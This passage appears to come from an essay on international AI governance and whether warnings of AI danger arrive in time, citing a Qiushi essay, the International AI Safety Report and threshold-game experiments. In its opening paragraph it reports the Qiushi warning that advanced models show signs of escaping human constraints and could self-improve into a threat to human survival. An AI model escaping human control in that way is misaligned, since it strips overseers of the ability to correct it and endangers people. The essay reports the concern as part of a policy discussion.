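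In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but Chinese officials can now raise the danger without seeming to repeat an American argument.

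### Would a warning come early enough?

The 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late to protect people. The ozone negotiators faced the same dilemma, but they could sign the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first scientific paper on the threat and still prevent most of the damage. Governments have much less time with AI, because developers release new models every few months.

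Laboratory results suggest that a late warning helps only if it is very precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups of six played a ten-round game, and some received better information about the threshold halfway through. The researchers counted how many groups contributed at least $120, which was the actual threshold when players knew it and the average threshold when they did not.

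| What the group knew | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $108 and $132 | 70% |

With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 percent was not statistically significant. Hurlstone, White and Newell then ran a larger experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Halfway through, they warned some groups that they would need about 150 tokens to be safe instead of 100. These groups contributed more, but only 28 to 36 percent reached 150, about the same as groups that had faced an uncertain threshold around 150 from the start. Even among groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly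 150, only 64 percent reached it. People may therefore fail to avert a disaster when doing so requires a large sacrifice, even if they all believe the warning.

Governments may also hear of a warning late. Australia is an American ally, but its government did not learn of the June break-in until September, according to Information Age.

After an AI disaster, rivals might disagree about what had happened. Xiao fears that governments will increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts. The source of a warning matters too. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering, but two months later Qiushi published a similar fear.

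Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos is the nearest thing so far to a warning that both the US and Chinese governments took seriously. It involved no disaster, and Trump and Xi agreed to talks soon afterwards. But it gave China a reason to build such models as well as to discuss them.
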